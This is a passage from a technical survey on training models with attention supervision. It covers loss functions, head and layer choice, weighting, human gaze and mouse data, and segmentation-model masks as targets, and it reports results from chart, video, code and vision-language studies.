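Matching losses can still help. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki obtained gains with KL, though their targets were more precise and they mostly tested on the same kind of task as in training. The comparison also depends on λ, because the same weight can have a much stronger effect with one loss than with another. Another compromise for noisy targets is a cosine loss, which depends mainly on the patches with high weights. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) got its best results with this loss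 when training a document search model on attention maps from a larger model.

### Stopping at a threshold

The plain mass loss keeps moving attention toward the evidence until all the weight is there. Zhao and colleagues limit this by replacing g with g/τ and setting the loss to zero once g reaches the threshold τ. With their τ of 0.40, the loss in the example is 0.69 before training and 0 after, and from then on only the task loss affects that attention map.

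They compared the cap with a pooled loss, (1 − ḡ)², where ḡ is the average evidence mass over the supervised heads. As they raised λ from 1/32 to 2, the average mass on the target rose from 0.67 to 0.77 with the cap and from 0.52 to 0.97 with the pooled loss. The capped averages are well above the 0.40 threshold because the loss stops pushing each head on each example once its mass reaches the threshold, and many head-example pairs exceed it.

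With the cap, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 84.4%, compared with 84.2% for a model without attention supervision. The cap therefore made the choice of λ matter less but did not improve the answers.

### Penalising attention to known distractors

A loss can also penalize attention to the wrong regions. To find distractors, Chen and colleagues take the three regions mentioned most often in the other questions about the same image and discard any that overlap too much with the evidence for the current question. The remaining regions are probably eye-catching but irrelevant. They add the sum of ln m over these regions, where m is the attention on each region, to an ordinary attention loss for the evidence. Training lowers the sum by reducing m, and the penalty doesn't restrict attention elsewhere.

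This penalty has no lower limit. If patch 1 is the distractor, the penalty is −0.36 at a weight of 0.70, −3.00 at 0.05 and −6.91 at 0.001. The push on the patch's score is 1 − m, so it grows from 0.30 to 0.95 as the weight falls from 0.70 to 0.05, and is strongest when the distractor already has little weight. A penalty of −ln(1 − m) would have a minimum of zero, and its push would equal m, so it would fade as the distractor lost weight.

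### Penalising input gradients outside the evidence

Networks without attention layers need a loss on another kind of importance map. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient of the output with respect to inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives the penalty for one example as:

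penalty = sum over inputs d of (M_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k ln p_k)²

M_d is 1 for an irrelevant input and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ is the brightness of an irrelevant corner. If the first class has probability p, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to x₂ is (1 − 2p) × w₂. With p = 0.9 and w₂ = 3, the derivative is −2.4 and the penalty is its square, 5.76. Training can remove the penalty by reducing w₂ to zero, which makes the classifier ignore the corner. It could also move p toward 0.5, where the derivative vanishes, but the task loss discourages such uncertain predictions.

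This kind of penalty is useful when a shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the real evidence does, because the task loss then does not favour the evidence. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) states the premise that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation should change the behaviour too. Input gradients are only partly faithful, because they describe the effect of small changes near a given input. Training can also use gradients to reward reliance on the evidence, as in HINT and SCR, two methods for visual question answering.

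The gradient penalty helps on only one of two versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In DecoyMNIST, grey patches at the edge of the image reveal the digit. Yang and colleagues report 52.8% test accuracy for an ordinary network and 99.0% with the penalty. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test. Accuracy there was 0.1% with or without the penalty, probably because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so marking a region as irrelevant cannot separate them.

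### Which attention weights to supervise

A loss on attention weights also requires choosing which token positions, heads and layers to supervise. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take the attention from the last answer token to the image, average it over the heads in each layer and supervise every layer. Deng and colleagues use all answer tokens but only selected heads. Both rescale the weights to sum to one within the image. With this rescaling, the loss can move weight from one patch to another but does not directly push weight from text to image. In Deng and colleagues' smaller model, the total weight on the image fell slightly during training.

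A loss on attention averaged over heads can be low even when some heads place little attention on the evidence, so heads can serve different functions. A separate loss for each head, which Zhao and colleagues use, pulls every supervised head toward the same region.

Deng and colleagues selected heads that had high scores for image tokens and already put much of their image attention on the evidence. This left 69 of 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B and 35 of 1,152 in the 8B model. In the smaller model, they compared several selections, with these average results relative to selected heads in layers 17 to 28:

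| Supervised heads | Difference from selected late heads |
|---|---|
| Random heads in the late layers | −3.9 points |
| Selected heads from all layers | about −5 points |
| All heads | about −6 points |
| Selected heads in the early layers | about −10 points |

In Zhao and colleagues' model, by contrast, the choice of heads hardly mattered. They ranked heads by how much accuracy fell when they replaced a head's attention weights with equal ones. Supervising the top three heads gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for three random heads. Their model has a single layer of eight heads that all attend to the image, whereas many of the 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B probably do something unrelated to locating evidence.

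The number of supervised heads mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues supervised all eight heads instead of none, attention to the organ named in the question rose from 9.2% to 12.9%. But shifts in attention between questions about the same image agreed less with expert boxes, which the researchers link to errors in the automatic targets.

The best layers to use also vary. Salamatian and colleagues supervise the first layers, where they found the exchange between text and image most visible. Liu and Chen freeze the language model and train a small added network that takes its input from layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their segmentation score fell from 57.3 to 40.0 when they used layer 30 instead. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trains a language model to reproduce a teacher's attention, and supervising only the final layer worked better than supervising the last two or three. These studies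 differ in models, tasks and targets, so none of their choices is a safe default for another model.

### Getting the weights out of fast attention code

Fast attention kernels, the routines that compute attention on graphics processors, do not store the full table of attention weights. This makes attention harder to measure. It also makes attention harder to train, because an attention loss needs the weights and the information for computing gradients through them. Storing the whole table for 4,000 tokens and 448 heads would take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

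Most losses use only a few rows of this table. For a loss on the last answer token, training code can run the fast kernel as usual and separately recompute that token's weights from its query and the stored keys. These weights take up 4,000 entries per head, or under 4 megabytes for all 448 heads.

The mass loss can be computed from the scores without applying the softmax. Deng and colleagues write it as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores over the whole image, minus the same quantity for the evidence region. This form avoids taking the logarithm of a weight that has been rounded to zero.

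### Setting the weight of the attention loss

Published values of λ range from 0.1 in *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* to 160 for one dataset in work by Yang and colleagues. These values are not comparable because the losses have different scales. For an image with 196 patches, 20 of which are evidence, moving from uniform attention to an even spread over the evidence lowers the plain mass loss by 2.28. The same change lowers the mean squared error against a mask of ones and zeros by only 0.009, about 250 times less.

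The same loss can need a different weight in another implementation. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reproduced a method that sums its attention loss over layers with a weight of λ = 3. The new code averaged the loss over 12 layers, so it needed λ = 36 to give each layer the same weight as in the original.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* repeats the advice to choose the gradient penalty's weight λ so that the task loss and the weighted penalty have the same order of magnitude. This can mislead when a loss contains a constant, which raises its value but has no effect on training. For example, cross-entropy against a mask of 100 patches, scaled to sum to 1, is never below ln 100, or about 4.6. Comparing the gradients of the two losses is more reliable than comparing their values.

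Researchers usually choose the weight on the attention loss by trying several values and comparing task performance on held-out data. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* found 0.5 best and attributes the weaker results at larger weights to the token objective having less influence. Choosing the weight by how well the attention maps match their targets would favour large weights even when the outputs get worse. Yang and colleagues select by accuracy × (1 − attention loss), which partly has this problem. The second factor also becomes negative if the attention loss exceeds 1.

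The balance between the attention loss and the classification loss can also change during training. Yang and colleagues train on the attention loss alone for the first 11 or 13 of 30 epochs. They then add the classification loss and increase λ by a tenth of its starting value each epoch, so it nearly triples by the end of training.

If λ is too high, the model matches the target at the expense of its task. With Zhao and colleagues' pooled loss, accuracy fell from 84.5% at λ = 1/32 to 82.9% at λ = 8, and it fell in all three training runs. Their uncapped mass loss at λ = 1/2 put over 99% of the supervised heads' attention on the target, and accuracy was 82.8% when they supervised all eight heads. Such concentration leaves little attention for useful context, and the model also learns any errors in the target. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* says a strong attention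 loss can hurt because the model overfits to noisy targets.

### How the model can route around the supervised heads

A low attention loss does not guarantee that the model uses the evidence. Suppose a supervised head puts 0.9 of its attention on the evidence, while an unsupervised head puts 0.9 on the distractor. If training shrinks the supervised head's output matrix, that head contributes almost nothing and the answer still depends on the distractor. The attention loss does not change, because it measures only the attention weights.

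Supervising every head does not rule this out. An earlier layer can copy information from the distractor into the vector at an evidence patch, and a later head that attends to the evidence then retrieves that information. As described earlier, researchers have also trained models so that the attention weights do not show their reliance on certain tokens.

Rerouting is plausible because the work of some heads overlaps. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) disabled heads that help small language models interpret ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, this had a small effect on average performance. By the final layers, disabling these heads in earlier layers did no more harm than disabling other heads. Other heads may therefore be able to do similar work, but the result doesn't show that attention supervision causes them to take over.

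Training can also change a head's attention without changing the head's own weights. Deng and colleagues supervised heads in layers 17 to 27 of Qwen3-VL-2B but trained parameters only in the first 14 layers. The supervised heads kept the same query and key matrices, but their attention moved because their input vectors changed.

Two interventions can help detect rerouting. The first applies the deletion test described earlier to the distractor. The second replaces the supervised heads' attention weights with equal ones after training, as Zhao and colleagues did to rank heads beforehand. If accuracy does not fall, the model does not need the attention pattern those heads learned.

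## Training on human attention data

An attention loss needs a target map. Researchers can get one by recording where people look while they do the task, or by asking them afterwards what mattered. But such data contain more than the evidence region, and a model that copies all of the data can get worse at the task.

### What each kind of human data records

Eye trackers record fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the quick jumps between them. People take in most visual information during fixations. The equipment handles one person at a time and needs regular recalibration. For *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), Sarch, Campbell and colleagues recorded 58 people, who used a chin rest while the tracker sampled the right eye 1,000 times a second. The participants earned $20 an hour and completed 7,109 trials. Salamatian and colleagues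 recorded 32 students looking at charts. Their tracker was off by 0.42 degrees on average, or about 17 pixels, which can be enough to mistake one line of small print for the next.

Mouse methods need only a browser, so many people can take part online. But the hand is slower than the eye, so mouse deblurring (the method of Das and colleagues) and click studies record deliberate choices and miss quick glances. Salamatian and colleagues chose eye tracking partly because of a 2017 comparison in which mouse data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15. Gaze maps also agreed considerably better between people than mouse maps did.

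For text, people can mark important words or explain their answers. Marking words took the two programmers about ten minutes per coding task. Explanations are harder to use because people differ in how much they say. Sarch and colleagues asked their participants to think aloud, but used the speech to train only one of their models because the amount of detail varied so much.

| Source | What it records | Cost | Typical error |
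|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Position and length of each fixation | Special equipment, one person at a time | Includes scanning, rejected objects and repeated looks |
| Mouse deblurring | Regions a person chose to sharpen | A browser and a few minutes of work | People stop too early or sharpen too much |
| Clicks | Separate points, without viewing time | A browser and a few clicks | Misses what people recognise despite the blur |
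| Marked words | Words a person considers important | Minutes of careful reading per text | Shows what people think mattered, which may not be what they used |
| Explanations | Reasons in the person's own words | Writing or speaking time | Leaves out steps that seem obvious |

Agreement between people is hard to compare across these sources because researchers measure it differently. The 0.62 for mouse deblurring is a rank correlation, while the 0.7 for marked words is a Cohen's kappa. The number of people per item also affects the training targets. ChartGaze, the dataset from Salamatian and colleagues, has 4,638 gaze maps for 4,638 questions, so each target includes one person's stray glances. These would partly average out with several people per question.

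### Turning gaze into a target map

A list of fixations has to be converted into a target map. Salamatian and colleagues added up how long each person looked at each pixel, took the logarithm so that a few long stares would not dominate, and blurred the result.

With blurs of standard deviation 20, 40 and 80 pixels, their smallest model, TinyLLaVA-450M, reached accuracies of 62.89%, 63.77% and 61.49%, compared with 62.58% when trained without an attention loss. The widest blur therefore made the answers slightly worse than using no gaze data, even though it produced by far the closest match between the model's attention and the target, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.39 at 40 pixels. A model can match a heavily blurred target without learning which bar in the chart matters.

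Video adds another difficulty because the scene moves between gaze points. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) used first-person video from head-mounted cameras and combined the gaze points from the 200 milliseconds before each frame. They used optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, to shift older gaze points to where the same object now appeared. They also tracked the pixels forward and back again, and dropped the gaze point if more than 60% of the pixels ended up over 20 pixels from where they began, because too much of the scene had changed.

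### Explanations and gaze for text and code

An early success with language came from natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another. Models can often guess the answer without using the premise. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained a model's attention weights toward words that people had used in written explanations. The share of attention on the premise and the separator token after it rose from 22.86% to 50.89%, and accuracy improved on both the original dataset and others. The attention figure is hard to interpret because separators are often attention sinks.

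Researchers have also used programmers' gaze to train models that work with code. *EyeLayer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 625 gaze recordings from 27 programmers to help train language models to summarise Java functions. The recordings come from an earlier system, *EyeTrans* (2024), which added gaze to a single transformer block and improved summaries by up to 6.39%. *EyeMulator* (2025) trained code models to mimic programmers' gaze.

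EyeLayer is a small module inside the language model. It computes an average vector for the code and uses it to predict the centre, width and weight of three bell curves over the token positions. The sum of the curves is the module's estimate of where a programmer would look. The module then makes a small learned change to each token's vector, with larger changes where the estimate is high. An additional loss trains the curves to match the recorded fixations. EyeLayer therefore supervises this estimate, and the heads' attention weights adjust without direct supervision.

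The models trained on 16,492 functions with summaries, with a batch of gaze data added about every 200 steps. BLEU-4, the measure used below, scores a summary from 0 to 100 by comparing its short word sequences with those in a reference text.

| Model | Fine-tuned without EyeLayer | Fine-tuned with EyeLayer | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.31 | 16.18 | 1.87 | 13.1% |
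| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.64 | 16.86 | 1.22 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.36 | 15.12 | 1.76 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.24 | 17.22 | 1.98 | 13.0% |
| CodeBERT | 14.35 | 15.39 | 1.04 | 7.2% |

The gains are consistent, but they may not come from the gaze data. The models in the first column have neither the gaze data nor the module, and the module adds parameters that also learn from the 16,492 summaries. A fair comparison would include the same module trained without the gaze loss.

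This gap matters more because of another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the module with a single bell curve on the same gaze data. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, this version's BLEU-4 score was 14.63, hardly above the 14.31 of the model without EyeLayer, and it scored lower than that model on two of the other three measures. Gaze data alone were therefore not enough for a clear gain. They conclude that one curve cannot describe how programmers divide their attention among several parts of a function, but the three-curve module could also be better simply because it is more flexible.

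### Charts

ChartGaze provides a cleaner comparison because the models with and without gaze supervision have the same architecture and train on the same questions. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions from chart captions, and all of them have yes-or-no answers. Salamatian and colleagues trained on 3,716 gaze maps, held out 922, and repeated each training run three times.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and gaze | Gain from gaze |
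|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 46.64% | 62.58% | 63.77% | 1.19 |
| InternVL2-4B | 49.86% | 63.91% | 65.45% | 1.54 |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.93% | 65.36% | 67.92% | 2.56 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 52.39% | 72.49% | 72.67% | 0.18 |

Before training, the models did little better than guessing. Most of the improvement came from training on the answers, and adding gaze data helped a little more. The gain from gaze was not statistically significant for ChartGemma, possibly because it had already trained on about 123,000 charts and had less to learn from gaze. For InternVL2-8B, a gain of 2.56 points on 922 questions would be about 24 more correct answers. The gain was stable across the three training runs, but it could be larger or smaller on other questions.

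Gaze helped more when there was less training data. It raised the accuracy of InternVL2-8B by 3.86 points with a quarter of the dataset and by 2.93 points with half. Trained with gaze on half the data, the model scored 66.51%, compared with 65.36% when trained without gaze on the full dataset. Adding gaze to each example thus improved accuracy at least as much as doubling the number of examples, which matters to researchers who can record only a few thousand.

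The gain also depended on the loss. Salamatian and colleagues tried four attention losses on TinyLLaVA, and only the weighted squared error did better than training on the answers alone, which gave 62.58%. The KL divergence gave 62.36%, and the other two gave 61.06% and 60.41%.

To see whether InternVL2-8B used the regions people had looked at, they blurred or masked parts of the charts at test time.

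| Change to the chart | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and gaze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.36% | 67.92% | 2.56 |
| Blur where people looked | 61.02% | 60.84% | −0.18 |
| Mask where people looked | 60.14% | 59.92% | −0.22 |
| Blur everywhere else | 64.10% | 66.82% | 2.72 |
| Mask everywhere else | 62.85% | 63.72% | 0.87 |

The advantage from gaze training disappeared when the regions people looked at were hard to see, but remained when everything else was blurred. This is good evidence that the better answers depended on those regions. Masking everything else reduced the advantage to 0.87 points, so the gaze-trained model also needed some of the surrounding chart.

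### First-person video

Pani and Yang reported much larger gains. They used about 33 hours of video from 80 people, sampled one frame per second, and had GPT-4V describe each frame. They trained five vision-language models to describe either the current activity or what the person would do in the next two seconds. They inserted attention layers between the vision encoder and the language model, and used a KL loss to pull the attention weights toward the gaze map.

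They scored the outputs by how closely their meaning matched the GPT-4V description, with 1 as the maximum. Across the five models, the score rose by 0.089 to 0.105 for predictions and by 0.049 to 0.069 for current activities. The models also did better on videos from another dataset, with gains of 0.050 to 0.088 for predictions. Because the extra layers remain in the finished model, one run of OpenFlamingo took 2.3 seconds instead of 1.7.

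Pani and Yang also tried other ways of training OpenFlamingo to predict what happens next:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model without gaze | 0.6525 |
| Added attention layers without gaze | 0.6701 |
| Gaze drawn onto the images | 0.6873 |
| Gaze coordinates supplied as text | 0.7021 |
| Attention loss with single gaze points | 0.6512 |
| Attention loss with gaze combined over 200 milliseconds | 0.7298 |
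| The same, without gaze points from frames that had changed too much | 0.7505 |

The added layers explain only a small part of the gain. The attention loss did not help with single gaze points, which may come from the middle of an eye movement or mark too small an area. It is less clear why 200 milliseconds of gaze makes such a large difference, since this is about the length of one fixation. Combining gaze over 400 milliseconds gave 0.7398, slightly less than combining it over 200 milliseconds.

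Some of the differences may be due to chance. In a separate experiment, Pani and Yang set the weight of the attention loss to zero, left the rest of the model unchanged, and got a score of 0.6317. This set-up appears to be the same as adding attention layers without gaze, which scored 0.6701. The gap of 0.038 is more than a third of the reported gain, and the scores have no error bars. However, all five models showed large gains, so chance is unlikely to explain all the differences.

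In these videos, the camera wearer usually looks at an object before reaching for it, so their gaze is evidence about the action the model has to predict. The benefit was much smaller when OpenFlamingo described the activity from a single image, where the score rose only from 0.6897 to 0.7014.

Gaze training may also reduce invented details. Evaluators checked both models' descriptions of 200 examples and found objects or actions that were clearly not in the video in 41 of the original model's descriptions and 28 of the gaze-trained model's. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 14 percentage points for the reduction, so the sample is too small to be sure.

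### Copying gaze or using it as a hint

All these methods pull some map toward gaze, but they do not test how closely a model should follow it. Sarch and colleagues made this comparison directly. They did not use an attention loss. Their model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, learned to write out its reasoning and to add the coordinates of the spot in the image that each step refers to. Gaze affected only the examples it learned from:

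1. People answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched for details in large images while an eye tracker recorded their fixations. They could zoom in and place markers on objects they had already counted.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, received the image, the question and the fixations, but not the correct answer. It wrote 25 candidate lines of reasoning with coordinates.
3. The larger model checked the candidates, and the researchers removed those with wrong answers, contradictions or too much repetition.
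4. The smaller model learned to reproduce the remaining examples, which came from 6,411 of the trials.
5. Reinforcement learning on other questions then rewarded correct answers and a valid format. It used no gaze data.

The researchers varied how the larger model used the fixations. It wrote a reasoning step for every fixation, used only some of them, or treated them as a prior, a hint about where to look, which let it ignore fixations and add places where nobody had looked. In a fourth version, the smaller model trained on the raw fixations together with the participants' speech. For comparison, the larger model also wrote some examples without gaze data and others with fixations from a different trial.

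Accuracy in the table is the average over six benchmarks, two each for charts, counting and visual search. Gaze match measures how well the coordinates the model writes predict where people looked. It is 0 if the coordinates predict no better than a uniform map, and each additional bit means the fixations are twice as likely on average. Predicting one half of the human fixations from the other half scores 1.97 bits.

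| Training examples | Accuracy | Gaze match | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze match after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a prior | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
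| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Fixations from other trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to copy every fixation matched human gaze best, but it was 9.4 points less accurate than the model that used gaze as a prior. Its accuracy was no better than that of a random-target control trained on fixations from other trials. The model often returned to things it had already examined and got stuck in loops. Reinforcement learning did not fully fix this, and the model remained 3.5 points behind the one that used gaze as a prior.

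Using only a selected subset of fixations recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using gaze as a prior, with freedom to add new places, raised accuracy by another 2.5 points, but the two conditions also differed in how the larger model wrote its examples. With every fixation or a subset, it wrote them in three stages, describing each fixated region, then its relevance, then the reasoning. With gaze as a prior or no gaze, it wrote them in a single stage. The cleanest comparisons are therefore between every fixation and a subset, and between no gaze and gaze as a prior.

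The prior raised accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with training without gaze. Training on the larger model's examples without gaze had already raised accuracy by 8.7 points, so most of the improvement came from learning to reason like that model. The extra gain came mostly from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points in counting and fell by 0.5 points on charts. The reported standard errors of 0.2 points cover only repeated tests of the same trained model, so a second training run might change the 1.1-point difference. After reinforcement learning, the models trained with and without gaze were equally accurate.

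In two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B, copying every fixation also worked worst, the subset worked better, and the prior worked best. For Gemma, copying every fixation lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 36.6%, while the prior raised it to 43.6%. Sarch and colleagues did not report a version without gaze for these models, so the results support using gaze selectively but not the claim that using gaze is better than not using it.

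The prior had a lasting effect on where the model pointed. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 1,500 pairs of answers, checking for one step in each whether the image supported the claim and whether the coordinates were on or near the right object. After reinforcement learning, both were true for 74.9% of steps from the model trained with the prior and 70.5% from the model trained without gaze. Two people who rated 100 of the outputs agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on whether both were true in 84% and 86% of cases.

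Training also changed how the model reasoned. Compared with the original model, the one trained with the gaze prior more often divided the task into steps, while the one trained without it did more checking of answers it had already given. Both strategies led to the same accuracy.

These measurements concern the coordinates the model writes, not its attention weights. Sarch and colleagues show a few examples in which the model's internal attention fell near the coordinates as it wrote them, but they do not measure how often this happens.

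### Whether human attention is the right target

People look at things for reasons that do not apply to a vision-language model. Human vision is sharp only in a small central area, so a person must look at objects one after another, while the model receives all image patches at once. People also look back at a chart legend instead of memorising it, and they fixate some objects only to rule them out. A target map built from all fixations also gives weight to the rejected objects.

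Gaze data can also leave out useful evidence. A person may recognise a large object without looking directly at it, so the target gives the object little weight. This is one reason letting the larger model add places beyond the fixations could help.

The order of fixations seems even less suitable for copying. Sarch and colleagues measured whether people looked at regions in the order the model mentioned them, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. For reference, they took half of a person's fixations, listed the regions that person had looked at longest, in order of first visit, and compared this list with the other half. The score was only 0.19, because people repeatedly return to the same regions.

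Still, human gaze and useful evidence overlap. When reinforcement learning rewarded the model trained without gaze for correct answers, its gaze match rose from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, although it never received human data. But a model can improve its answers without matching gaze more closely. A model that skipped the training examples and learned to give coordinates only through reinforcement learning reached 66.7% accuracy with a gaze match of 0.60 bits. It was more accurate than the model trained with gaze as a prior was before reinforcement learning, despite a lower gaze match.

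Whether human attention is a useful training target therefore depends on the purpose. If a model has to predict a person's next action, the person's gaze is directly relevant, whatever the limits of human vision. If a person has to check the model's reasoning, accurate coordinates are useful even when they do not make the model's answers more accurate. If only the answer matters and good training examples are available without gaze, the results from Sarch and colleagues give little reason to pay for eye tracking. ChartGaze suggests an exception when training data are scarce.

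### Letting people correct the model's maps

Much of the effort of recording human attention for a whole dataset goes to examples that the model already handles well. An alternative is to show people the model's importance maps and have them correct the wrong ones. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called GRADIA that takes this approach. Users adjust an image classifier's maps, and the classifier then trains on both the correct labels and the adjusted maps.

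Gao and colleagues tested GRADIA on classifying people in photographs by gender. Raters judged the retrained classifier's attention maps to be better, but its predictions improved only when training examples were limited. ChartGaze similarly showed larger gains with less data. The higher ratings are weaker evidence than the better predictions, because they show only that the maps are plausible. Users who see the model's map first may also accept a plausible map that they would not have drawn themselves.

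*Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the annotation work further. Users click on the relevant part of an image instead of drawing its outline, and the system selects the images for them to annotate. The aim is to stop a classifier from relying on the fact that some things, such as boats and water, usually appear together.

Suppose the maps are wrong for 1,000 of 10,000 images, and users have time to annotate 500. A random selection would include about 50 images with wrong maps. If half of the images the system selects have wrong maps, users would correct 250 instead.

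The rule for selecting which images users check has to suit the error they are looking for. A common approach is to choose images on which the classifier is uncertain. But a classifier that recognises boats by the water may be very confident about every boat at sea, and its uncertain cases would be boats on land, which are rare in the training data. Users would also need to check some images at random to find the wrong attention maps among the confident predictions.

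## Training on targets supplied by other models

Human attention data are slow to collect, which limits how many targets people can supply. Deng and colleagues instead trained vision-language models on 332,480 masks drawn by other models. They report that extracting search phrases takes about 0.04 seconds and drawing a mask takes 0.18 seconds, so the whole set would take roughly 20 hours of computing.

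Automatic targets also contain errors. The effect of these errors depends on whether the model that supplies the targets (the teacher) fails on the same inputs as the model in training (the student). Suppose the student misses the evidence in 20 of 100 images and the teacher misses it in 10. If these failures are independent, both miss it in about 2 images, so the teacher corrects the student in 18 images and misleads it in 8. If all 10 of the teacher's failures are among the student's 20, the teacher never misleads the student but corrects it in only 10 images. In the other 10, both models attend to the same wrong region, so the attention loss is low and training leaves the error in place.

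### Early targets for translation and captioning

When a translation model produces a word, it computes attention weights over the words of the source sentence. Older statistical systems used word aligners, programs that estimate from many translated sentences which words correspond. In 2016, several groups used these aligners to supervise attention. They ran an aligner over the training sentences, turned its links into a target map for each translated word, and added an attention loss. If the aligner linked a word to two source words, each could get a target weight of 0.5.

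Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, reported that supervising attention improved both the alignments and the translations from Chinese to English. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, translated product titles from online shops and raised the BLEU score from 18.6 to 21.3. They had also given the model each product's category, so attention supervision explains only part of the gain.

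If an aligner links the wrong words, the translation model learns to attend to the wrong word. An aligner and a translation model that learn from the same sentences are both likely to make mistakes on rare words, because those sentences contain few examples of them.

The same year, in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model to attend to the part of the image that shows what it is naming. For some images, people had already linked phrases in the captions to regions. Other images had only outlined objects with category labels, which the researchers matched to words in the captions automatically. This training improved both the attention maps and the captions. Matching by category fails when an image shows several objects of the same kind. For example, the label "person" fits every player on a football pitch.

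### Masks from segmentation models

Newer segmentation models accept a phrase such as "man wearing green shirt" and can pick out one person among several. Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, used such masks to train AGE-VLM, a model built on a Llama language model with one billion parameters. They added cross-attention layers, in which text tokens attend only to the image, and supervised them as follows:

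1. Florence-2, a vision model that follows text instructions, receives an image and its caption and draws a polygon around the object most related to the text.
2. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects, turns the polygon into a precise mask.
3. The mask is shrunk to the grid of 576 image tokens that the language model receives.
4. An attention loss rewards overlap between the mask and the cross-attention weights, averaged over heads. Because these weights sum to one, the loss differs from the mass loss described earlier only by a constant.

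Mahajan and colleagues trained the model in four stages. In the third, they applied the attention loss to 77,000 captioned images. They then trained one version of the model on instructions without the attention loss, while they kept it for another version on 150,000 images with questions. The comparison model had the same added layers but was never trained with the attention loss.

| Benchmark | No attention loss | Attention loss for captions only | Attention loss for captions and questions |
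|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, all questions | 40.38 | 43.85 | 39.22 |
| POPE, presence of objects | 85.11 | 87.34 | 85.18 |
| OCRBench, text in scenes | 148 | 149 | 126 |
| OCRBench, key information | 51 | 59 | 33 |
| CV-Bench, 2D | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CV-Bench, 3D | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Supervision on captions alone improved six of the seven scores, most of them slightly. Adding supervision on questions made four scores worse than with no attention loss. The largest relative drop was in extracting key information, for example from receipts, where the score fell from 51 to 33.

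The masks may explain this drop. Mahajan and colleagues say their model did no better than an older one on HallusionBench because SAM's signal does not capture text in charts and figures. A question about the total on a receipt needs a mask on one printed line, but a model that outlines objects is more likely to mark the whole receipt. That mask does not help the student find the line, and a mask on something else would draw the student's attention away from the line. Small language models also tend to struggle with fine print, so they most need correction where the teacher is weak.

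Deng and colleagues used a newer segmentation model and supervised only selected heads. Their masks come from a pipeline with three steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, extracts phrases that name visible objects, along with details such as colour and position. It takes them from image captions or, for questions, from the reference answers.
2. SAM 3, which finds objects that match a short phrase, proposes regions for each phrase. The confidence threshold is only 0.15, so that it also catches small or difficult objects.
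3. Software merges the regions for a phrase into one mask and discards the mask if it covers more than 60% of the image.

The gains over the original models were uneven. Qwen3-VL-2B's score on HallusionBench rose from 44.1 to 49.1, a relative improvement of 11.3%, which the paper highlights. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the same model rose from 67.5 to 68.1, or about one more correct answer out of 191. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.0 points on MMVP, about 12 of 300 questions, and lost slightly on MME. Each result comes from a single training run.

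The gains are larger when compared with models trained on the same data with only the next-token loss. That training lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's HallusionBench score to 35.3, almost 14 points below the version trained with masks. The attention loss may therefore help partly by limiting damage from the training data. Deng and colleagues don't report a run with random masks, which would show how much the masks' content matters.

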